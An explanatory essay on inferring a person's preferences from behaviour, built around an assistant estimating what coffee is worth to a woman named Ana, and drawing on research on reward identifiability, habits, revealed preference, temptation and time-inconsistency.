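The pleasure of making coffee might instead grow with the time it takes. Suppose a cup is worth 8 minutes to Ana, and each minute she spends making it gives her pleasure worth 0.6 of a minute. A 20-minute cup is still worth a net 0, and a 7-minute cup is worth 5.2. With *b* at 0.65 instead of 0.26, these values fit the record exactly as well. The assistant's mistake here is in the supposedly harmless choice of scale, because it assumed that a minute spent making coffee is as great a loss to Ana as a minute spent on anything else.

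An assistant might choose the simplest explanation. According to Amin and Singh, the method that Ng and Russell proposed in 2000 breaks ties partly in this way, by favouring reward functions that are zero almost everywhere. An assistant that counted the things Ana finds rewarding would choose A, which has one, over B, which has two. This rule for choosing between explanations would add no evidence about Ana.

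### Observations that would separate them

Suppose all of Ana's coffee-making equipment is broken, but a new café has opened nearby. Fetching a cup takes 10 minutes, and the walk gives her no pleasure. On reading A, the trip is worth a net 10 minutes to her, so she goes. On reading B, a bought cup gives her the coffee without the making, so the trip is worth a net −2 minutes and she stays at home.

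Ana's choices are noisy, so one such morning wouldn't show for certain which reading is right. With *b* at 0.26, she goes to the café 93 per cent of the time on reading A and 37 per cent on reading B. If she stays at home, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 9. If she goes, they shift towards A by a factor of only about 2.5, and three trips in three such mornings would shift them by about 15. A café 14 minutes away, halfway between 8 and 20, would be a more even test. She would go 83 per cent of the time on reading A and 17 per cent on reading B, so either choice would shift the odds by a factor of nearly 5.

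Amin and Singh distinguish between two kinds of unidentifiability, and the café shows which kind this is. Unidentifiability is representational if two reward functions would produce the same behaviour in every possible environment. They are then two ways of writing down the same incentives, and nothing is lost by picking one. Amin and Singh do this by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Unidentifiability is experimental if the reward functions would produce different behaviour somewhere, but the observer hasn't yet seen the person in an environment where they do. Readings A and B are of this second kind. (Potentials don't appear in their classification, because they attach rewards only to states, and shaping usually attaches them to moves between states.)

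They also count complete indifference as representational. A perfect maximiser who cared about nothing could behave in any way, including exactly as Ana does, so no experiment could rule out indifference. Under the noisy-rational model, the assistant can easily rule it out, because someone who didn't care would make coffee on about half of all mornings.

Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square called *x*. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, less than *x* and pass through *y* whenever a shortest path to *x* allows. Moving the walls shows which explanation is right. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it values *y*. In another, it goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11, just as Ana might accept a worse cup from a nearer café.

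An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need few experiments. Amin and Singh first find the agent's best and worst states by offering it direct choices between pairs of states. For each other state, they offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. They adjust the odds with the same kind of halving search that could find the value of Ana's cup. The number of experiments therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

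They concede that such power is unrealistic. For an experimenter with a limited set of environments, they propose choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They simulated this with mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When the learner saw only one maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5, half the range of possible values.

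Cao and colleagues show that two environments are often sufficient to identify a person's reward function, except for a constant. A person's choice reflects the immediate reward of an action plus the value of what it leads to, and a single environment reveals only the sum. An observer can usually separate the two by watching the person act on the same reward function in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, or with two different discount factors. Cao and colleagues warn that the calculation can be unstable in practice. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward.

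Ana's broken grinder changed how long coffee takes, which was enough to fix the total at 20 minutes, but it didn't supply the kind of second environment the theorem requires. The only way to get a cup was still to make one, so making coffee and having it always happened together. Amin and colleagues point out that the cooperative game between human and robot described earlier was set in a single environment, so it didn't resolve the unidentifiability either.

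### Predicting behaviour in changed circumstances

Recent work shows how much a method must assume for its results to carry over to new circumstances. Adversarial IRL, introduced in 2017, is meant to separate the lasting part of a reward function from the potential automatically, while training a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the machine's own. Kang finds that the separation works under four conditions, and the ambiguity returns if any one of them fails. Rewards must depend only on the state, each action must always have the same result, the states must be well enough connected and covered by the data, and the training must reach its exact optimum.

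The condition on rewards would determine the result in Ana's case before any observation. If the assistant's model has states for "cup" and "no cup" but none for being in the middle of making coffee, it can't represent the pleasure of making coffee. The method would then infer something like reading A, even if B were true.

Transport researchers need predictions of this kind because planners want to know what drivers will do when a road closes or starts charging a toll. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) reviewed research on how people choose routes and plan their days in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. They warn that a reward function which reproduces present behaviour may not predict the effects of a toll or closure. They found good evidence for planning across whole road networks, but little from actual interventions or from moving a model to a different network. They accept success on unseen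 trips as evidence that a model predicts well for the population and network it was tested on, but they require an intervention, or data for which the true answer is known, to show that it has recovered what travellers care about. By this standard, an assistant that correctly predicted Ana's next 60 ordinary mornings would not have shown that it knows whether to serve her coffee.

### What Ana believes is in the tin

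So far, Ana has known what she was getting. Suppose now that the tin in her kitchen contains decaf. She may not care about caffeine and value the taste alone at the full 20 minutes. Or she may value the taste at 2 minutes and caffeine at 18, and wrongly believe that the tin contains ordinary coffee. She behaves the same way in both cases, and chooses well given what she believes.

Choices like Ana's depend on both beliefs and desires. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that economists and IRL researchers both assume people maximise expected reward, given what they believe their actions will do. If Ana thinks the coffee contains caffeine with probability *p*, and caffeine is worth *k* minutes to her, a cup is worth 2 + *pk*. She might be certain it contains caffeine and value caffeine at 18 minutes, or think there is a 50% chance and value it at 36. The cup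 is worth 20 minutes in both cases, and the assistant sees only that total, so it can't tell which case is true.

The identifiability theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the person's beliefs are correct. Cao and colleagues estimate the probabilities of each action's consequences from what follows it, and assume that the person acts on the same probabilities. An assistant doing this would observe that Ana never gets caffeine from making coffee, conclude that she spends all 20 minutes for the taste, and keep buying decaf.

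If Ana read the label on the tin, what she did next would depend on why she drinks coffee. If she drinks it for the taste, she would still make it on 97 per cent of ordinary mornings. If she drinks it for the caffeine, a 7-minute cup would now be worth 2 − 7 = −5 to her, and she would make it on about one morning in five. She might also have corrected her belief after sixty mornings without the expected effect, but only if she noticed its absence.

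In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how much an observer can prove about an AI agent's choices in new circumstances when the agent's beliefs are hidden. Their observer has two advantages over the assistant. It can see how well each outcome scores by the agent's own standards, and it watches the agent in an environment where the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct.

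Even so, prediction can fail. Bellot and colleagues give an example in which an AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose recovery also depends on blood pressure. The AI knows exactly how each treatment works out among its present patients. A new group of patients then takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that both match all the earlier data. On the first, treatment 1 would succeed in 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20 per cent. On the second, treatment 0 would succeed in 80 per cent and treatment 1 in 40 per cent. The observer can't tell which set of beliefs the AI holds, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

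They also prove that an observer can rule out a choice exactly when its highest possible success rate is below the guaranteed minimum for another choice. In the example, 40 per cent of the original patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. All of them recovered under treatment 1, so the AI must believe that this treatment would succeed in at least 40 per cent of the new patients. Under treatment 0, half of them recovered, which is 20 per cent of all patients. The other 60 per cent of patients never had that blood pressure while the observer was watching, so the AI could believe that all of them would recover with it. Treatment 0 could therefore succeed in up to 80 per cent of the new patients, which is more than treatment 1's guaranteed 40 per cent, so the observer can't rule it out.

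These limits get closer together the more often the new circumstance has occurred in the data. If it has never occurred, the limits for every option are 0 and 100 per cent, so nothing can be ruled out without further assumptions. The assistant has never seen Ana being served a cup or reading the label on her tin, and unlike the observer in the example, it can't see how good any outcome is for her.

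## When a routine is a habit

Ana may also make coffee out of habit, because she has walked into the kitchen where she has made it on so many mornings. The explanations so far, from the taste of the coffee to the pleasure of making it, all assume that she makes it for a purpose. If habit explains part of her record, a cup may be worth less to her than the 20 minutes the assistant has estimated.

### How a habit starts an action

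Psychologists generally accept that when someone repeats an action in the same setting, a link forms in memory between the action and some cue in that setting (Gardner, Rebar and colleagues, 2024, *What is habit and how can it be used*). After enough repetitions, the cue can set off the action. Psychologists disagree about which part of this process to call the habit, but for Ana the important part is the learned link. Her cue might be the sight of the kettle, the sound of her alarm or the end of her shower. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits*, describe the result as rigid repetition that can start without intention and continue to the end with very little conscious control.

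A habit links a cue to an action, but not to the action's result. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows that it recently closed for renovations. When he notices his mistake, he heads for another door. An observer who inferred his goals from his path would conclude that he preferred the closed door.

People don't always act on their habits. In Gardner and colleagues' account, a cue triggers an impulse to act, which competes with other impulses, including those that come from the person's intentions. The person acts on whichever impulse is strongest at that moment. The theory they draw on also predicts that someone who can't follow an impulse will begin to feel a conscious desire to act. For example, a habitual phone-checker who tries to ignore a notification feels a growing urge to look. If her grinder broke,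 Ana might similarly feel an urge for coffee that she never notices when the routine runs smoothly.

A habit can start an action, carry it through, or do both. On some mornings Ana may decide she wants coffee and then make it without thinking, each step setting off the next. On others she may start filling the kettle without deciding to, and then pay close attention to the grind. How often she makes coffee depends mainly on the habit of starting. But a kitchen camera mostly records how she makes it, and her practised movements could look the same whether or not she decided to begin.

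Starting a behaviour out of habit and carrying it out habitually are both common. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had 105 adults in the UK and Australia report on their current behaviour six times a day for a week. By the participants' own account, 65 per cent of behaviours were habitually started, 88 per cent were habitually executed and 76 per cent were in line with their intentions. At least 23 per cent of behaviours were therefore habitually executed but not habitually started, so the assistant shouldn't treat a smooth performance as a sign that Ana began out of habit.

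### Making the result worthless

To find out whether an action is habitual, researchers make its result worthless and see whether the action continues. This is the outcome-devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains the procedure. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then let it eat its fill, or give it a drug that makes it associate the pellets with nausea, and return it to the lever. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat has to rely on what it already knows.

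The rat will press less if it knows that the lever brings pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them. Rats do press less after moderate training, but after long training they keep pressing even though they no longer want the pellets. An observer who saw both groups only while they were hungry might think that both were pressing to get food.

The tin of decaf would give Ana a test of this kind. If she read the label and still made coffee as often as before, the assistant might conclude that she drinks it for the taste, but a strong habit could produce the same behaviour.

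In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tried a similar test on people, using stale popcorn. They gave each of 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn, either an hour or seven days old, and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people ate from the same kind of box in a meeting room while watching music videos. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and measured habit by asking people how often they ate popcorn in cinemas.

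People rated the stale popcorn 2.72 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.56 for the fresh, and the gap did not depend on how strong their habits were. But how much less they ate when the popcorn was stale depended on both their habits and the room they were in. The table shows the estimated reduction, as a percentage of the box.

| Habit of eating popcorn in cinemas | Fall in the cinema | Fall in the meeting room |
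|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 points | 11 points |
| Moderate | 20 points | 17 points |
| Strong | 10 points | 23 points |

Neal and colleagues concluded that people with strong habits ate the same amount of stale and fresh popcorn in the cinema, because the 10-point fall was not statistically significant. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 23 points less of the stale popcorn to 4 points more. These people may have cut back considerably. The change in the pattern between the two rooms is better evidence, though it was only just significant (p = 0.043).

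In a second experiment, 89 people ate popcorn in the cinema from a box with a handle that determined which hand they ate with. When people with strong habits ate with their usual hand, staleness did not significantly reduce how much they ate. With the other hand, they ate 13 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, a difference just short of significance. Eating in an unfamiliar way seems to have interrupted the habit, so their dislike of the stale popcorn had more effect on how much they ate.

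An assistant that watched only the cinema regulars might have concluded that they valued stale popcorn almost as much as fresh, although they rated it clearly lower. Neal and colleagues measured habit only by frequency, which is what the assistant knows best about Ana. With 58 cups on 60 ordinary mornings, she would count as having a strong habit, but someone who loves coffee would also drink it often.

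### Coffee, tiredness and practice

Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, asked 112 American college students what made them drink coffee, then recorded their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, an account from the researchers' university, the students thought tiredness was about twice as important as habit. In the week's records, habit was as strong an influence as tiredness.

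Mazar and Wood measured habit by asking students how regularly they drank coffee in a given context and how automatic it felt. They also used an exploratory measure based on each student's history of drinking coffee in specific situations. In an article for CNN (2022), the researchers suggest that people find habit an unsatisfying explanation, and so say they drink coffee to ease their "morning fog". Participants in their research still overrated the influence of inner states when they had a financial incentive to be accurate, and also when they explained other people's behaviour. Someone watching Ana could therefore overrate the influence of her inner states too.

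The week of records doesn't show that habit, rather than liking, led the students to drink coffee. A student who loves coffee may drink it regularly in the same places, and regularity was part of the measure of habit. Mazar and Wood's other experiment is better evidence of cause, because they controlled what people practised. They had 809 adults recall a positive, negative or neutral memory, to influence their mood, and then press a left-hand or right-hand key repeatedly. They then asked the participants to help by doing extra trials, and the participants answered by pressing one of the keys. People who had practised the key that now meant "no" refused more often than people who had practised both keys equally. They tended to attribute their answer to their mood.

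So practice can change what people do without giving them any new reason to do it. But a single key press is much easier than spending 20 minutes making coffee, and it leaves less time to reconsider.

Tiredness makes a coffee routine harder to interpret in another way. If Ana makes coffee more often after a bad night, the obvious explanation is that caffeine is worth more to her then. But people also seem to act more from habit when they are sleepier than usual. McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, collected 3,755 reports from 105 adults over a week. Each report recorded how sleepy a person was and how automatically they had begun what they were doing. (These were probably the same people that Rebar and colleagues studied, since the two papers share three authors, the countries, the number of participants and the schedule.)

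People's behaviour was slightly more habitual when they were sleepier than usual. Each point above a person's usual level on a ten-point sleepiness scale went with a rise of 0.14 in habit strength on a seven-point scale, and this explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in habit strength. People who were generally sleepier than others were no more habitual. The analysis didn't adjust for time of day, which could account for some of the link, because people may be sleepiest early and late, when they do many of their most routine things.

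### Adding a habit to the choice model

In the noisy-rational model, Ana's choice depends only on what a cup is worth to her and how long it takes. A habit can enter the same formula as a separate term, *h*:

ln(chance of making coffee ÷ chance of skipping it) = *b*(*v* − *c*) + *h*

The new term measures how strongly the cues in the kitchen push Ana towards making coffee, whatever the coffee is worth. If *h* is 0, the model is the same as the earlier one. If *h* is 2, the habit multiplies her odds of making coffee by about 7.4. When a cup is worth exactly the effort it takes, this raises the chance that she makes one from 50 to 88 per cent.

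Suppose *h* is 2 every morning. The ordinary mornings give *b*(*v* − 7) + 2 = 3.37, so *b*(*v* − 7) = 1.37. The mornings with a broken grinder give *b*(*v* − 20) + 2 = 0, so *b*(*v* − 20) = −2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 13*b* = 3.37, so *b* is still 0.26, but *v* is now 20 − 2 ÷ 0.26, or 12.3 minutes.

The assistant has no evidence that *h* is 2, however. Its two equations now contain three unknowns, and the right-hand side of the formula can also take this form:

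*b*[(*v* + *h* ÷ *b*) − *c*]

The record therefore determines only the sum *v* + *h* ÷ *b*, which is 20 minutes, and any part of that sum could come from habit.

| Habit term, *h* | Minutes that habit adds, *h* ÷ *b* | Worth of a cup, *v* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 3.4 | 13 | 7 |
| 5.2 | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, coffee is worth nothing to Ana and she makes it purely out of habit. All five rows fit the 72 mornings equally well and give the same prediction for any other preparation time. If the habit stayed equally strong, watching her make coffee in 10 minutes, or in 35, would therefore not separate *h* from *v*.

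The difference between the rows matters once the assistant tries to help. Suppose it finds a café, and fetching a cup takes Ana 15 minutes. If a cup is worth 20 minutes to her, the trip leaves her 5 minutes better off. If it is worth 12.3 minutes, she loses 2.7 minutes. In that case she has also been losing 7.7 minutes each time she made coffee with a broken grinder, or about 46 minutes over the six cups.

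If Ana spends the extra minutes out of habit and not because she enjoys making coffee, she loses nothing of value when the assistant brings her a cup on an ordinary morning, and she saves 7 minutes of effort.

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines habit and value in a similar way to make simulated people more believable. Its program scores each possible action by adding two weighted numbers, one for how well the action serves the character's goal and one for habit strength, and picks the action with the highest score. The weights add up to 1, and stress, depletion or a heavy mental load shifts weight from the goal to the habit. For Ana, this would mean that *b* falls while *h* becomes more important. The program assigns each character its habit strengths in advance, but the assistant would have to infer Ana's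 from what she does.

A day-to-day change in *h* is easy to mistake for a change in *v*. Suppose that six of the 12 broken-grinder mornings followed bad nights, and that Ana made coffee on four of those and on two of the other six. Her log-odds of making coffee are then 0.69 after a bad night and −0.69 otherwise. With *b* at 0.26, a cup could be worth about 5 minutes more to her after a bad night, or *h* could be 1.4 higher. With so few mornings, the difference could also be chance. The small effect that McLaurin and colleagues found makes a large change in habit seem less likely, but their seven-point scale does not convert into *h*.

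The estimate of 12.3 minutes also depends on the habit being as strong when the grinder is broken as on other mornings. A broken grinder may weaken the habit, because it interrupts the usual movements, as using the other hand did for the popcorn eaters. Suppose *h* is 2 on ordinary mornings and 0 when the grinder is broken. The second equation is then *b*(*v* − 20) = 0 again, so *v* is again 20 minutes, and the habit instead lowers *b* to 1.37 ÷ 13, or 0.11.

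So a habit of the same strength could lower the estimate by nearly 8 minutes or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the habit persists through the interruption. A morning when the kettle also fails and coffee takes 35 minutes would help distinguish these cases. If the habit persists at full strength, Ana makes coffee about 2 per cent of the time on such a morning. If the habit disappears whenever the routine is interrupted, she makes coffee about 17 per cent of the time, because her choices are less sensitive to effort than the assistant thought.

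### A coffee already drunk and an unfamiliar kitchen

To separate *h* from *v*, the assistant needs a morning when only one of them changes. Suppose a friend brings Ana a takeaway coffee early one morning, and she finishes it before she goes into the kitchen. If a second cup is worth nothing to her and takes 7 minutes to make, she makes one 14 per cent of the time if *h* is 0 and 55 per cent of the time if *h* is 2. If she makes it, the odds that *h* is 2 rather than 0 rise by a factor of about 4, and if she doesn't, they roughly halve.

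This works only if the second cup is close to worthless to Ana. If it is worth some unknown amount, the assistant again has two unknowns and one observation. The first such morning may also be the most informative, because Ana would drink the second cup and might remember the next time that she hadn't enjoyed it. Rats in the outcome-devaluation test get no pellets, so they learn nothing new during the test.

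Alternatively, the assistant could observe Ana in a kitchen without the usual cues. Suppose she rents a cottage where coffee takes 20 minutes to make, and her habit doesn't carry over. She makes coffee on half of the mornings if a cup is worth 20 minutes to her, but on about 12 per cent if it is worth 12.3 minutes. Neal and colleagues point to research on people who moved house. While they lived in the same place, their habits had persisted with little influence from their goals, but moving seemed to free them to act on those goals.

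The cottage test has its own difficulties. Neal and colleagues didn't know which features of the cinema had prompted people to eat, and the assistant doesn't know what prompts Ana. If her cue is waking up, it will be present at the cottage too. She may also be on holiday, when 20 minutes matter less to her, which would make coffee look more valuable than it is at home.

### How strong are human habits?

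Rat experiments suggest that repetition makes animals insensitive to results, but the evidence for this in people is weaker. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to induce habits in people through longer training and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that they would get no more shocks there. If longer practice had formed a habit, the students who had practised more should have been more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal, but they weren't.

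Only one earlier experiment had shown the effect in humans. Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, then let them eat their fill of one snack. People who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack than people who had trained for one day. De Wit and colleagues tried to repeat this result in two of their five unsuccessful experiments.

These failures don't rule out a strong coffee habit, since 33 trials in a single session are very little practice compared with 58 mornings in the same kitchen. But everyday tests haven't settled the matter either. In *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018) gave people a cover for their house key and, after several weeks, switched it with one from another key. Gardner and colleagues cite this study among those suggesting that the persistence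 of habits in laboratory animals does not reliably carry over to people in real life. They add that observational studies often find no sign of habit overriding a firm intention to do the opposite. The cinema-goers disliked the stale popcorn but, as far as anyone knows, hadn't resolved to stop eating it.

De Wit and colleagues also question what it means to fail the outcome-devaluation test. People may continue with a useless action because their habit is strong, or because they are bad at adjusting their behaviour to their goals. If Ana makes a second cup after the takeaway, she may have a strong habit (a high *h*), or she may not have considered whether she wants more coffee (a low *b*). With *b* and *h* both at 0, she would make the second cup half the time, which is hard to tell from the 55 per cent that a habit of 2 predicts. The second cup would not be good evidence that she values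 coffee in either case.

Even a strong habit is evidence that Ana valued coffee at some time. Habits form through repetition, and people usually repeat an action because they intend to. Some people form habits on purpose, to help them stick to a plan when they are tempted to do something else. A person who doesn't feel like exercising may also go to the gym because she knows that being there will set off her usual routine. If Ana formed her coffee habit on purpose, it came from what she cared about then, though her tastes may have changed since.

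Most habits also seem to match what people currently intend. In Rebar and colleagues' data, 65 per cent of behaviours were habitually started and 76 per cent were in line with intentions, so at least 41 per cent were both, which is at least 63 per cent of the habitually started behaviours. This makes the bottom row of the table, in which coffee is worth nothing to Ana, less likely, though it doesn't show how much she would give up for coffee.

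The assistant can use this to narrow the range. If Ana would still spend 7 minutes on a cup without the habit, *v* is at least 7 and *h* is at most 3.4. Apart from sampling error, a cup is then worth between 7 and 20 minutes to her, and the assistant's original estimate is the top of that range.

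## When people choose what they would not endorse

Suppose Ana wants to give up coffee because she thinks it spoils her sleep. Every evening she means to have tea the next morning, but she still makes coffee as often as before, so the assistant's record and its estimate of 20 minutes a cup don't change. If the assistant starts bringing her coffee in bed, it will be working against her wish to quit.

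Habit might explain part of this, but Ana may also want the coffee badly at half past seven and wish she didn't. In that case the assistant is right about what she wants when she chooses, but that doesn't settle whether it should help her get it.

### Is there a preference behind the choice?

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that needed no facts about people's minds. If Ana makes coffee when she could have had tea, she reveals a preference for coffee, and "preference" means only that she made this choice. The theory requires only that her choices be consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call revealed preference the most explicit attempt to infer preferences from behaviour, and often an acceptable approximation. They add that someone who fails to achieve a goal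 she could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail.

Amartya Sen attacked the theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), asking why anyone should expect choices to be consistent if nothing lies behind them. Taking coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday is a contradiction only if both choices express one underlying ranking. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners who each look after themselves end up worse off than if each had acted as though he cared about the other. An observer who saw them act that way would credit them with a concern that neither has. Sen also objected that the theory gives no weight to what people learn by introspection or by talking to each other. This objection applies directly to Ana, because nobody has asked her what she prefers.

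In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Hausman describes a preference as a mental state that ranks options by everything the person considers relevant. He argues that it leads to a choice only in combination with her beliefs. Ana, for example, may choose the tin of decaf because she wrongly believes it contains caffeine. A view like Hausman's can also describe someone who ranks tea above coffee but reaches for the coffee, which Samuelson's definition cannot.

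Johanna Thoma replied to such criticisms in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She accepts that an economist has to know how a person sees her options, so "coffee that Ana believes contains caffeine" is a legitimate description of what Ana chose. But she argues that once the options are described as Ana sees them, Ana's preference among them can still be a fact about her choices.

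Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that there is always a true preference to find. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they criticise economists who treat biases as errors and try to work out what a person would have chosen without them. They argue that these economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives little reason to believe in such an agent. An assistant that subtracted the effects of Ana's craving and tiredness from the 20 minutes would be assuming that a definite number remains. Perhaps she just wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening.

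The dispute is partly about how to use a word, but it also affects what evidence the assistant should look for. A follower of Samuelson who suspects that Ana would rather not drink coffee will look for another choice of hers that shows it.

### Tea only, or tea and coffee

In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described how people may limit their own options to avoid temptation. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, explains their theory with a dieter choosing between two restaurants that are identical except that one serves no dessert. The dieter knows the chocolate cake will be hard to resist, so he picks the restaurant without it. Someone who felt no temptation would never gain by having fewer options.

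The theory splits a decision into two stages. First the person chooses a menu, which for Ana is the set of drinks she keeps in the house. Later she chooses a drink from it. Each drink has a commitment value *c*, which is its worth to her if it is the only drink available, and a temptation value *t*. At the moment of choice she goes by the sum, *c* + *t*. Looking ahead, she values a menu at

*U* = (highest *c* + *t* on the menu) − (highest *t* on the menu)

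The subtraction represents the harm that temptation does. It applies even if the dieter resists, because Gul and Pesendorfer assume that self-control is unpleasant, so she enjoys a salad less when she has to choose it over a cake.

Suppose Ana drinks tea whenever she skips coffee, and tea scores 0 on both scales. The table compares two women who would behave the same way in the kitchen.

| Minutes of effort | Ana loves coffee | Ana wants to give it up |
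|---|---|---|
| Commitment value of a cup | 20 | −10 |
| Temptation value of a cup | 0 | 30 |
| Sum at the moment of choice | 20 | 20 |
| Sum minus 7 minutes of effort | 13 | 13 |
| Value of having only tea in the house | 0 | 0 |
| Value of having tea and coffee, on an ordinary morning | 13 | −17 |

Gul and Pesendorfer's model has no noise, but if we add the noisy-rational rule at the moment of choice, both women make coffee on 97 per cent of ordinary mornings and on half of the mornings when the grinder is broken. The woman who wants to give up coffee would spend up to 17 minutes a morning to keep it out of the house. When the grinder is broken, having coffee in the house leaves her 30 minutes worse off whatever she does. If she makes coffee, she loses 10 minutes on the cup and 20 on the effort, and if she has tea, she loses 30 resisting the coffee.

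Milli proves that this problem is general. For any record of a person's choices from any number of menus, there is another possible person who would have made all the same choices but has exactly the opposite commitment values. This is because any commitment values can fit the record if each temptation value is set to keep the sum of the two the same. Observing more mornings of coffee would not help the assistant, because every choice depends only on that sum.

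Choices between menus do help. If Ana would rather have only tea in the house than tea and coffee, that one comparison distinguishes the two women. The number of possible menus grows very fast as drinks are added, reaching 1,023 with ten drinks. But a menu's value depends on only two of its items, the one with the highest sum and the most tempting one, so these menus fall into at most 100 groups of equal value. Milli uses this to recover a full ranking of menus from a number of comparisons that grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

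An assistant might not need to ask, since people sometimes choose menus where others can see them. Ana, for example, chooses one whenever she shops. Someone who drinks coffee daily but buys it in pricier single sachets may be trying to limit how much they drink. The broken grinder could also be a clue. If a repair would have taken a day and Ana left it for twelve, she may not have been in a hurry to get her coffee back, although she may also have been busy.

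However, Milli assumes that the person foresees her temptation and chooses menus accordingly. If Ana buys beans every Saturday, sincerely believing they are for guests, her shopping will be as misleading about what she values as her morning routine is.

### Wanting coffee and liking it

Ana may also want coffee without enjoying it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) draws on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain. Liking is close to how good something tastes, and wanting is closer to appetite or craving. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Rats deprived of salt begin to want an intensely salty taste that they normally dislike, even before they have tried it again and found that they now like it.

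Economists define preferences only by what a person picks. Sotala illustrates the problem with this definition using a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, even though they understand that they will get the two treats on the other tray. Someone who inferred their preferences from this behaviour would conclude that they like having fewer treats.

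Sotala gives more weight to liking than to wanting when choosing what a machine should learn, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. It would help if Ana craved her coffee but found every cup disappointing, provided that the assistant could tell, but its record contains nothing about how she feels. People can also like something without approving of it. Ana may enjoy every mouthful and still want to stop because she would rather sleep, and an assistant that served whatever she liked would keep serving her coffee.

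Sotala also mentions the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a drug addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. A single ranking of options cannot represent the second desire, which is about the addict's own wants rather than the drug.

### Inferring a weakness along with a preference

If a person's weaknesses follow a pattern, a program might infer the pattern and the preference together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that does this for false beliefs and for time-inconsistency, the tendency to make plans and then abandon them. One example is a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model could predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values.

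They model time-inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a benefit or harm delayed by *d* counts for 1 ÷ (1 + *kd*) of its full size. A larger *k* means a more impatient person. For Ana, let *k* be 1 and measure delays in half-days. Suppose a cup of coffee gives her pleasure worth 80 minutes straight away and reduces her sleep that night by an amount worth 120 minutes.

| When Ana considers an ordinary morning's coffee | Pleasure | Lost sleep | Effort | Total |
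|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evening before | 40 | −40 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| In the morning | 80 | −60 | −7 | 13 |
| With no discounting | 80 | −120 | −7 | −47 |

In the evening she plans to have tea, but in the morning she makes coffee. When she chooses, the cup is worth 80 − 60 = 20 minutes to her before counting effort. This matches the assistant's estimate, so these figures fit all 72 mornings. If she counted the lost sleep in full, she would see each ordinary cup as a loss of 47 minutes.

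Evans and colleagues distinguish naive time-inconsistent people, who expect to keep to their plans, from sophisticated ones, who know that they will give in. A naive Ana leaves the beans in the cupboard, while a sophisticated Ana gets rid of them. In the researchers' example, Alice walks to a vegetarian café for lunch by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to avoid passing it. Alice's path makes little sense if she simply preferred doughnuts, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started.

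The program calculates how probable different combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise are, given the observed walk. In one test, the same person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, after a detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as random.

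The researchers compared the program with people. In one experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker had chosen the café before and knew the area. They rated temptation as the best explanation of both walks, judging that Alice had given in to it and Beth had avoided it. In another, participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. They more often suggested that the walker had different tastes or didn't know which places were open. The program also ranked those explanations above temptation.

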